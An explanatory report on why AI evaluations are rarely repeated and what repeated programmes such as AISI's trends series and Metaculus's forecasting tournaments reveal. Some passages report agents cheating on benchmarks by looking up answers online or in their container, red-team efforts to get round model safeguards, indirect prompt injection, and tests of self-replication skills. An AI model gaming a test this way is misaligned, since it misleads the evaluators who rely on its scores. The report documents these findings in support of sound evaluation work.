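# One-off AI evaluations and repeated assessment programmes

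## What a single evaluation shows and what repetition adds

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves, to inform a decision about using or regulating it. Companies evaluate their models before release, and academics evaluate models to find out what they can do. The UK government has tested the most advanced models since November 2023, through the body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 125 evaluation papers and sorts them into six traditions, whose researchers often work separately and use the same terms in different senses.

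Most of these tests are one-off evaluations, which a team designs for one study or one release with no plan or means to run them again. A repeated assessment programme is a standing programme that runs comparable tests in successive rounds and publishes the results as a series, much as a statistics office does with inflation. Each round is one complete run of the programme's tests on a set of systems. AISI has such a programme, which had studied more than 30 systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, and it planned to publish regular editions of the report. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its own programme in July 2026 with three tests and results from a single model. It intends to expand to hundreds of tests and keep a public leaderboard up to date (NIST, 2026).

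### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a team collects 200 real software faults to measure how well a model can repair them. Each fault is an item, meaning a single question or task in the test. A benchmark is a published set of items with a scoring rule.

The protocol is the set of rules the team follows when it runs the test. It covers the prompts, the tools, time and computing power the model may use, the number of attempts it gets, and the scoring. Evaluators usually measure computing power in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

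A language model on its own only produces text. It needs a scaffold to open files, run code or try again after a failure. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. On SWE-bench, a public benchmark of software faults, AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the best model using a minimal scaffold.

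Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance during a test. The methods in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* include rewriting prompts, changing the model's settings, training it further on similar tasks, building a better scaffold and getting round its safeguards. Too little elicitation understates what a model can do, but tuning prompts on the same items used for the reported result can overstate it. To guard against this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends dividing up the test items. As a starting point, it suggests using a few for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result, with nobody looking at those final items until tuning is over.

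Scoring is simple when a program can check the answer, as with a software repair. For open-ended answers, the team needs human experts with a grading guide, or a second language model that applies the guide. AISI uses both, and calibrates its automatic graders against the experts' scores.

Readers can judge whether a model's score is high or low by comparing it with the scores of a human group. On AISI's private question sets, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model that scored 45% on both would be better than the human group in biology but slightly worse in chemistry.

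Evaluators need to describe the system as exactly as the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the system's name and version, whether it is an original model or one trained further, and the conditions it ran under, such as its settings and whether the evaluators used a chat window or a programming interface. Few evaluators record all of this in the same way. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

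### From one score to a claim about change

If the model repairs 62% of the 200 faults, that figure describes one system under one protocol on one date, which is why AISI calls an independent evaluation a snapshot. In AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes two uses of such a figure: measuring how well the model does on these 200 items, and estimating how well it would do on the larger population of similar faults.

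A claim about change needs two results from tests that differ only in the system tested. Burden and colleagues explain that benchmarking relies on keeping the test conditions constant, so that any difference between the results must come from the systems.

A year later, a second team might report 70% for a newer model after using different faults, a scaffold that lets the model run the code and see what fails, and two attempts per fault instead of one. Nobody could then tell how much of the 8-point gain came from the model.

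The extra attempt could account for the whole increase. If a model repairs a given fault with probability *p* on each of two independent attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The gain over a single attempt is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero for faults the model always or never repairs and largest for those it repairs half the time. Suppose the older model always repairs 42% of the faults, has a 60% chance of repairing another third on each attempt, and never repairs the rest. The same model then scores 42 + 20 = 62% with one attempt and 42 + 28 = 70% with two.

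The newer model could also be much more than 8 points better if the second team's faults were harder.

One fix is a bridge run, in which the second team also tests the older model on the new version of the test. If the older model scores 66% there, the newer one leads by 4 points under the new conditions. The lead may still be different under the old conditions, because some models benefit more than others from a generous protocol. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, and that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. The measured rate of progress therefore also depended on the budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend in the length of cyber tasks they could complete was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task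 than at 2.5 million.

Constant conditions are necessary, but the choice of conditions affects the results. The International Network distinguishes between judging outputs and producing them. Evaluators should always score every model by the same criteria. Whether they should also give every model the same prompt depends on what they want to learn, because a poorly suited prompt gives little evidence of what a model could do with a better one.

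### Three kinds of repetition

People who call for evaluations to be repeated may have any of three exercises in mind.

| Purpose | What stays the same | What differs | What a gap between scores may mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking a result | System, items, protocol | The team or the occasion | Error, chance, or an unreported difference in protocol |
| Comparing successive models | Items, protocol | The model | One model is better at these items |
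| Watching a deployed system | The product's name, items, protocol | The date | The provider has changed something |

Repeating an evaluation to check its result is ordinary replication. The scores shouldn't be expected to match exactly, because a language model's output can vary between identical requests even at the settings that should make it most predictable. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, which left nothing to compare it with. Scores from several organisations could be compared on the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of those they differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold.

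That threshold does not account for chance, so some of the 94 gaps may be noise. Other teams will struggle to find out which, because in 96.5% of the cases Reuel and colleagues examined, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on the model's output length. Where developers and outside evaluators had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers gave none.

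Tracking progress usually means comparing successive models on a stable test. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) gives an early example, in which language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The institute later reported that models had overtaken its doctoral-level comparison group on open-ended biology questions in 2024 and were well ahead by 2025. Both findings show improvement, but they do not form one series, because the later one uses different questions and a different scale, which scores models relative to human experts.

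McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter comparison in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same scaffold, prompts and token budgets on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five separate times, both with and without being told whether its answers were right. The newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. But they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. AISI's researchers could see these losses, which an average would hide, because successive models faced identical tasks.

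This control made the results harder to compare with other people's. McFadyen and colleagues used at most 100 tasks from each of the five benchmarks and allowed far more tokens than usual, and they warn that their absolute scores are not directly comparable with published ones.

One way a stable test can lose its usefulness is through saturation, when the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. This happened to AISI in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tests.

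Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A model trained on test items may score well from memory, so its result is a poor guide to how it would do on new ones. A programme therefore has to replace items eventually, and every replacement puts the like-for-like comparison between rounds at risk.

The remaining exercise is to test one deployed system repeatedly. Most people use a model through an online service, and the provider can change the model, its hidden instructions or the machines it runs on while keeping the same name. The resulting change in the system's behaviour over time is called drift, whether or not anyone announced an update.

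In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for drift in 189 model services from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each service the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely first tokens of its reply. These probabilities vary between requests, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent windows of 24 requests and flagged only jumps that were large both in absolute terms and relative to the service's own history. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. All but three of these involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to stay fixed. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

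Chauvin and colleagues' method costs about 14 cents a year for hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $332 for hourly runs of a 100-question algebra test. It can detect that something changed, but not what changed. Someone still has to run a proper set of test items to learn whether the answers got better or worse.

### What repetition is for

In the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) report *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, Staneva describes the ambition to develop public measures of AI that policy makers could use as they use figures for economic growth, inflation or unemployment. Like any other measures, these should be valid, reliable and fair, but they should also meet four further criteria.

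The measures should be understandable, which for the OECD means five to ten measures, each with a small number of levels and a description of what AI can do at each level. They should also be comprehensive, covering all the key aspects of AI that bear on its large-scale effects. Because these two requirements are in tension, the OECD builds each headline measure from many components that specialists can consult separately. Finally, the measures should be relevant to policy, which requires comparing AI abilities with human ones, since governments want to know which tasks may pass from people to machines.

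The fourth criterion is repeatability, which Staneva divides into three parts: repetition at regular intervals, so that decision makers hear of a surge in the technology when it happens; standardised and reliable instruments; and an institutional home with an established way of getting input from experts. The OECD had experience with repeated assessment, having asked experts to rate AI on its adult skills test in 2016 and again in 2021. The same project later produced the OECD AI Capability Indicators. A good one-off study can meet the other three criteria and use standardised instruments, but regular intervals and an institutional home have to come from outside the study.

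AISI repeats evaluations to track what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, so that governments can review and change their response. Besides testing on a schedule, AISI would test again when a provider adds a tool such as web search or significantly updates the model. It would also do so when outsiders publish a new agent framework, because a better framework can help users get more out of an unchanged model.

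## Why an evaluation built for one study is rarely run again

AISI reruns its tests because testing is its job. Most evaluations, though, come from teams that set out to write a paper. Once the paper is out, researchers get little credit for running the evaluation again, and the project's money may have run out. The software and the models are usable only for a limited time, and the test itself may have become too easy.

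### New benchmarks get the credit

A paper introducing a new benchmark is much easier to publish than one that only reports how this year's models score on an existing benchmark. Nobody seems to have directly measured how reviewers treat the two kinds of paper, so the evidence comes from what happens to benchmarks after publication.

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected data on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing for *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022). Many of the benchmarks were never widely used, and a large share quickly approached saturation.

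*No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found 401 benchmarks in papers on AI models for satellite images and other geographic data. The three most popular accounted for 10.6% of all evaluations, and most of the others appeared in one or two papers. The number that appeared in a single paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025, though other researchers may still adopt some of the recent ones. The most popular benchmarks were absent from 35% of papers, which makes the models in those papers hard to compare with anyone else's.

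*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 38.2% of those it reviewed took material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. But a new test built from old questions still starts a new series. The review recommends that anyone who adapts an older benchmark compare results on the new version with results on the original, which amounts to a bridge run.

Maintenance seems to bring little reward either. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 safety benchmarks that appeared between November 2022 and November 2024. Benchmarks with a prominent author drew more citations, and those with working code drew more than those with no code available. How often authors updated the code made no detectable difference to citations, although a sample of 31 could miss a weak effect. Citations therefore give researchers less reason to maintain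 their code than to publish working code in the first place.

Citations are only a rough guide to how widely a benchmark is used, because there is no central record of which benchmarks people run. Nobody seems to have published a count of benchmarks with a maintenance plan either. In *BetterBench* (2024), an early attempt to judge benchmarks over their whole life, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices. Most of the 24 did not make their results easy for others to replicate.

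### The team and the money move on

Running an evaluation again requires someone who understands the code and money for using the models. A research grant usually pays for both only until the project ends. By then the student who wrote the code may have left, and nobody else may know why one task needs a longer time limit or which items are faulty.

There is little direct evidence on how often a lack of funding ends an evaluation, but funding has clearly been uneven. In December 2024, Pillay reported in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* that nonprofits and governments created most public evaluations. Marius Hobbhahn, who directs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Pillay that AI companies sometimes paid for running an outside evaluation. These payments did not cover the far greater cost of developing it.

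Evaluations with human users are even harder to keep going. In *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) list the practical obstacles to studying how people use an AI tool over a long period. Researchers have to fix bugs while the study is running, recruit participants and keep them from dropping out, and explain what the long study can show that a single session could not.

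An evaluation project can stall even when its team plans to continue it. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publicly ranks AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues planned to maintain it for the next two years and keep adding new models. By April 2026 the HAL team had paused adding new models to work on the reliability of its measurements, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

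### The software stops working

An agent benchmark needs a working computer environment for every task. Its developers usually supply this as a container, which bundles the programs and files the task requires. Building the container often involves downloading other people's software from the internet. Unless the developers specified exact versions, a build a year later may bring in different software, or fail because a package has disappeared.

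*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project on shared infrastructure for agent benchmarks, ran into both problems. In several benchmarks, the official solution failed the benchmark's tests, usually because the environment had changed since release, so a perfect model would fail those tasks too. If a programme reran such a benchmark without first checking the official solutions, it could report a decline caused by broken tasks rather than by the models.

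Teams that repair a benchmark separately can end up running slightly different tests under the same name. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The Laguna developers moved many tasks to newer package versions and stored their own copies of the outside software for others. This made the benchmark more reliable, but another team might make different repairs.

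Chu and colleagues measured how common such repairs are. Two researchers independently tried to run the code for each of the 31 safety benchmarks, with a limit of four hours for setting it up. They counted the better of the two attempts:

- 39% of the benchmarks ran as supplied.
- Another 29% ran after changes, most often to fix mismatched package versions or file paths that did not exist.
- 10% had code that did not run.
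- The rest had no code to run.

The newer benchmarks did no better than the older ones.

Code also breaks when a company changes the interface that programs use to access its models. Kapoor and colleagues had to repair several scaffolds after OpenAI stopped accepting one setting for its o3 and o4-mini models. Before they built shared software for HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week.

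### Providers withdraw the models

A team that repairs its old code still cannot restore a model that existed only on a company's servers once the company shuts it down. Providers usually deprecate a model, meaning they announce its withdrawal, before shutting it down.

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, checked the models used in 74,029 papers on language processing against the providers' official schedules. Since 2018, 20,575 of the papers had used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of these had used at least one model that its provider had since deprecated, and 34.3% had used at least one that no longer ran. For 1,348 papers, none of the closed models they had used from the three companies still ran.

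Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Dong and colleagues often had to work from a family name such as "GPT-4", and they could not date vaguer names such as "ChatGPT". They therefore regard their figures as lower bounds.

Medical research has the same problem with retired models. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In about 42% of them, the model had already been retired by the time of publication or was due to be retired within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that cited it were published after its retirement.

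When a model is withdrawn, a repeated programme mainly loses the chance to do a bridge run, in which the same model is run on the old and new versions of a test to link their scores. With yearly rounds, a model that is available for 16 months can be tested in two rounds at most. If the programme changes its test in the third year, it can't run that model on the new version. It has to link the versions through other models, which it can only do if it tested them while they were available.

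Retiring a model also prevents researchers from correcting mistakes. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, used a commercial service to test how consistently eight open models analysed the same prompts. The service withdrew four of them within ten weeks. A ninth model had returned no usable answers, and Sarkar later suspected that a time limit in the test software was the cause. The service had withdrawn that model too, so Sarkar could not check.

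Open-weight models make it easier to repeat an evaluation, because anyone can keep a copy. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend them for research that others will need to reproduce over a long period. But someone still has to provide the hardware to run them, and one of the models in Sarkar's study had 675 billion parameters. A programme that tracks the most capable systems also has to include closed models.

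### What a run costs

In an ordinary question-and-answer test, a model replies once to each item, but an agent may need dozens of steps for a single task, and each step requires at least one paid request to the model.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost, at June 2026 prices, of running three recent models on five agent benchmarks with the same scaffold. One run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults, cost $715 for Anthropic's Claude 5, $760 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $935 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All five benchmarks cost $5,699, $3,095 and $2,747 respectively. Claude 5 was the cheapest model on SWE-bench Verified but the most expensive overall, so a programme can't estimate its budget from one benchmark.

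Testing ten models every quarter means 40 runs a year. The table below shows several published costs multiplied by 40. The HAL figure is an average from Kapoor and colleagues, who spent about $40,000 on nine models and nine benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and the cost shown is Hugging Face's estimate for o1, an older OpenAI model.

| Test | One run of one model | Ten models, four times a year |
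| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | $715–935 | $29,000–37,000 |
| All five benchmarks in Shi and colleagues | $2,747–5,699 | $110,000–228,000 |
| HAL's nine benchmarks | about $4,400 | about $178,000 |
| PaperBench | about $9,500 | about $380,000 |

A programme with a varied set of agent tests would therefore probably spend between $110,000 and $230,000 a year on model fees. Testing cheaper models could reduce this. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 for one agent on eight HAL benchmarks, or $32,000 for 40 such runs. But the newest and strongest models, which are usually the priority for testing, tend to be expensive.

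These totals mostly assume one attempt per task, which gives little evidence of whether an agent is reliable. Hugging Face cites a customer service benchmark on which performance could fall from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Eight attempts per task would raise HAL's original cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the quarterly programme's from $178,000 to about $1.4 million a year. Salaries, servers and bridge runs would add to these costs.

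Methods for saving money work less well for agent evaluations than for simple questions. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut some question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping almost the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction was by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

Shi and colleagues tried stopping each attempt early. They trained a small program on records of other agents attempting the same benchmark, and it ended an attempt once it could predict the result with enough confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut input tokens by 33% and output tokens by 29%, and changed each agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough for a developer choosing between two designs, but less suitable for a programme meant to detect a change of one or two points between rounds.

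A government institute could afford any of the programmes in the table, but a university group whose grant has ended probably could not afford even SWE-bench Verified alone.

### Tests become too easy, or leak

Models can quickly saturate a test, which leaves little reason to run it again. Pillay recounts that researchers released GLUE, a language test, in 2018 and considered it solved a year later. Models matched human performance on its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, after about two years.

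In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) classed 29 of 60 language model benchmarks as saturated. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. The sample consisted mainly of benchmarks in active use, so it leaves out the many that people tried once and abandoned.

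The exact count also depends on how one measures saturation. Akhtar and colleagues divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance. If the result is *R*, their saturation index is exp(−*R*²). An index near 1 means that chance could easily explain the gap, and they counted a benchmark as saturated if its index was 0.7 or above.

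Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with *n* items as if it had only √*n*, to stop very large tests from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 500-item test and the fifth-best scores 85%. With this adjustment, the index is about 0.77 and the test counts as saturated. With the ordinary standard error for 500 items, the index is about 0.003 and the test still separates the models well. They found that changing such settings kept the benchmarks in a similar order but moved most of them into a different category, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the figure of 29.

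Saturation is sometimes good news. If a test is sound and covers a well-defined skill, near-perfect scores may mean that models have mastered the skill, so there is less reason to keep measuring progress. The test can still be useful for evaluating cheaper models or checking that a new version has not become worse.

Leaks are harder to deal with, because publishing the items helps others repeat a test but raises the risk of contamination. An agent may also find the answers during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found in their logs that some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, instead of solving the task. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* describes a simpler problem, in which the answer file sits in the same container as the agent.

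Keeping the items private makes leaks less likely, but it may not prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of the 60 they studied were private. Faulty tests can also limit scores. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some tasks in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training.

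### When one run is enough

Some studies don't need a second run. If a study shows that something is possible, later models cannot make that finding false. For example, a few confirmed cases of agents looking up their answers are enough to establish that agents can do this and that evaluators should check for it. A study that explores a new method, such as stopping attempts early, may also need only one run, since its main product is the method. People who adopt the method will have to test it on their own models anyway.

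This argument doesn't apply to claims about how often something happens or which model is best. It is weakest for claims that models cannot do something. When Epoch AI, a research institute, announced its FrontierMath problems in November 2024, the available models solved 2% of them. A month later, OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2%.

Results on safeguards need similar care. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute got round the built-in safeguards of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of its tests. This showed that those safeguards could fail, but not whether the next model's would.

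A single run also has to produce valid results. Kapoor and colleagues threw out their results for one scaffold on TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, after finding that test data had leaked into the scaffold. They found the leak by analysing the saved logs, without paying to repeat the runs.

Hugging Face objects to repetition for a different reason, which is that people are paying for the same runs several times. A company, a university, an auditor and a journalist may all test the same model on the same benchmark because none of them can see the others' detailed outputs. Sharing those outputs would save money, but it is unclear how much. *Evaluation Cards* found few duplicate results in the public record, though many duplicate runs may never appear there. Old outputs also can't show how a new model performs, or whether a deployed one has changed since it was tested.

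### Could someone repeat this evaluation today?

Time and money can often make up for missing code or a missing maintainer, but they cannot recover lost outputs from a retired model. Researchers can still test new models without those outputs, but comparing the results with the old ones is much harder.

- Items: Can you get every item in the exact version the study used, or will the owner run them for you? Have the items leaked, and do the best models already score near the top?
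- Code: Does it run on a new machine with fixed software versions? For agent tasks, do the official solutions still pass?
- Scoring rules: Are the grading guide and any automatic grader available? If the grader is itself a language model, can you still use the same version?
- Model versions: Does the study give exact versions, the service it used and the test dates? Which of the models still run, and when will the others go?
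- Raw outputs: Did the team publish the answers and logs for each item, so that you can rescore them without the original model?
- Maintainer: Is there a named person or organisation that still answers questions and repairs faults?
- Funds: Does the study report how many tokens it used and what it cost? Who would pay for the next run at today's prices, including repeated attempts and staff time?

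## What is lost without repetition, and what repeated series have shown

When nobody reruns an evaluation, its result stays in the literature while companies replace the systems it describes. Readers may mistake an old result for a current one, and they can't tell how fast AI is changing. A few programmes publish results from successive rounds, so readers can compare what each round suggested on its own with what the whole series showed.

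### Results that are out of date when people read them

A result starts to go out of date before anyone can read it, because analysis, writing and peer review take time. People then continue to cite it as it becomes more outdated.

A third of medical papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired the model, which gives some idea of the delay. Anthropic had released the model's successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eight months before the retirement, so at least a third of the papers came out after the model had been superseded.

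New models can arrive in quick succession. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan, has a report on each model the company tests. The five newest reports, dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, cover three models from Google DeepMind and two from OpenAI. Researchers who chose a study's models on 9 November would have missed all five.

The delay matters most when abilities are changing quickly. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that this had probably been true at the time but that AI forecasters were now close to human performance. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the new view, but the tournament results below support it.

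Most authors never publish an update like this. Journals have no reason to retract a paper whose result was correct when the authors obtained it.

The date of an old result can easily get lost as people cite it. Suppose a paper reports that one version of a model gave unsafe advice in 40% of cases in March 2024 tests. A second paper cites it as evidence that "language models give unsafe advice in 40% of cases". A review published in 2026 cites the second paper, and the claim appears to be two years newer and to cover every model. Even a careful reader may be unable to trace the claim back to the version tested, since few papers identify it exactly.

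The old figure may also be the only one available because nobody has run the test again, and people may reasonably decide that an old number is better than none. A repeated programme gives them a newer number to cite.

Old test results usually understate what AI can do, because models tend to improve. Old safety results could be wrong in either direction, because a company may have strengthened its safeguards since the test, or its next model may misbehave more often.

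### Developers' scores that do not join up

Companies usually publish test scores when they release a model. These scores could form a series, but only for tests reported with every release.

If a company reports ten benchmarks with every release and replaces three at random each time, seven of the original ten will remain after one new release and about five after two. After four, only two or three will remain, too few to show much about overall progress.

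Companies can have good reasons to drop a test, such as when models already score near the maximum, but they can also choose the tests that make a new model look best. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* found that leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, mostly tested their models on different benchmarks for responsible AI, which made it hard to compare the models' risks.

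The choice of test can change which company appears to be ahead. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports Gray Swan results in which the seven models whose agents cheated least on tasks all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's newest models, however, were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A company that published only its better result would be accurate but could mislead readers about how safe its models are.

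An independent tester's results can have gaps too. Gray Swan has 78 model reports, but it has cheating scores for only 20 models and chemical and biological misuse scores for 54. Its reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same date, but the first contains 16 results and the second contains nine, so at most nine can be compared between the two models.

### AISI's two years of tests

The Frontier AI Trends Report shows what a testing body can learn by repeating its tests. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the report's main subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies until the report was published in December 2025,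 so the public had little access to the series during its first two years.

AISI found that models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The 2025 result alone would not have shown this roughly fivefold rise in less than two years.

AISI also measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert, as the nonprofit METR does in its time-horizon series. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete without help was doubling roughly every eight months. If a larger token budget made that trend 60% steeper, as in AISI's later study, the doubling time would fall to about five months.

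The tests of autonomous behaviour included skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Success rates on tests of these skills rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests were simplified and covered the skills separately, so a 60% success rate does not mean that a model could escape from a company's servers 60% of the time.

The results on safeguards are the best example of something a single round would have missed. AISI's experts found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, so someone looking at any one round would have concluded that safeguards don't work. But between two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find a general method of getting help with biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours, roughly a 40-fold increase in effort. The experts had probably become more skilled in the meantime, in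 which case the real improvement was even larger.

One large study in 2025 could have measured much of the rise in cyber ability by running every model still available on the same tasks, but it could not have tested models that companies had already withdrawn. It would also have had trouble reconstructing the safeguard results, because experts who had spent two years breaking safeguards would probably get through the older ones faster than they had the first time. And it would have come too late to inform any decision the government made in 2024.

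### Forecasting bots against professionals

In forecasting, a later study can't fully replace earlier rounds. If a team gave today's models the questions from a 2024 tournament, the answers might already be in the models' training data. A fair test has to ask about events before they happen.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run repeated tournaments since 2024 in which developers enter bots, programs that use language models to research a question and estimate probabilities. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions, and Metaculus hides their answers from the bots. The main tournament now takes place every four months, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*.

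The spring 2026 round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus compared the bots with the professionals on 99 of the questions. It picked a team of the ten best bots using only the questions the professionals had not answered, so that a bot could not get onto the team by being lucky on the 99. It then combined each team's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions.

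The teams' head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the professionals gave 60% to what happened and the bots gave 49%, the bots would score about −20. If the bots gave slightly more than 59%, they would score about −1.25.

The table below shows the average score in all six rounds, taken from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A clear win means the professionals' lead was statistically significant.

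| Round | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? | What a reader might conclude from this round alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | Professionals are better |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No | Bots may be catching up |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | Professionals are far ahead |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | Professionals are far ahead |
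| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | The teams are close |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | The teams are close |

A reader who saw only the round from late 2024 might have expected the bots to draw level soon, but they did much worse in the next two rounds. Even the first four rounds together, a year of results by mid-2025, gave little sign that the gap was about to close. Metaculus was surprised to find no clear trend in them, and noted that the bots' true score could have been about −15 throughout.

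The change between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to put down to chance. The 95% confidence interval was −28.63 to −11.41 in the earlier round and −4.87 to 2.37 in the later one, so the two don't overlap. The bots also improved on every type of question:

- Yes-or-no questions: from −14.8 to −2.51.
- Multiple-choice questions: from −32.9 to −5.02.
- Numeric questions: from −23.2 to 3.47.

There were only nine multiple-choice questions and 21 numeric ones in the spring round, so those results are less certain.

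The earlier fall, from −8.9 to −17.7, is harder to interpret. In the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus introduced multiple-choice questions, on which the bots did worst, and simplified how it chose the bot team. These changes may account for some of the apparent decline.

The series also has no comparison with professionals between the second quarter of 2025 and the start of 2026, the period in which the bots caught up. A comparison during that time might have shown whether they improved gradually or all at once.

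As part of the programme, Metaculus runs its own bots, which have used nearly the same prompt since 2024. This helps to separate the effect of better models from that of better scaffolds. Metaculus's best bot finished between first and fourth in three of the first four rounds and sixth in the other. In spring 2026 none of its bots reached the top ten, and only one, which used GPT-5.1, reached the top 20. In a separate comparison among Metaculus's own bots, that bot averaged 11.32 points and one based on the older o3 averaged 8.46, but their confidence intervals overlapped.

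This suggests that outside developers gained a lot from better scaffolds as well as from newer models. But competition had probably increased too, which would push Metaculus's bots down the ranking even if scaffolds had not improved. In the second quarter of 2025, 54 developers competed, while outsiders entered 111 bots in spring 2026.

The small gap in the summer doesn't prove that AI now equals the best humans. Wilson reports that the 0.26-point lead was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but a test with about 100 questions can miss a small difference. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The result also applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 entrants scored −12.08. A one-off study of typical bots in the same season could have found a wide gap.

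The result also depends on the measure. In the spring round, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the average scores were nearly level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

A second series, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, using "parity" to mean that the two groups' results were statistically indistinguishable.

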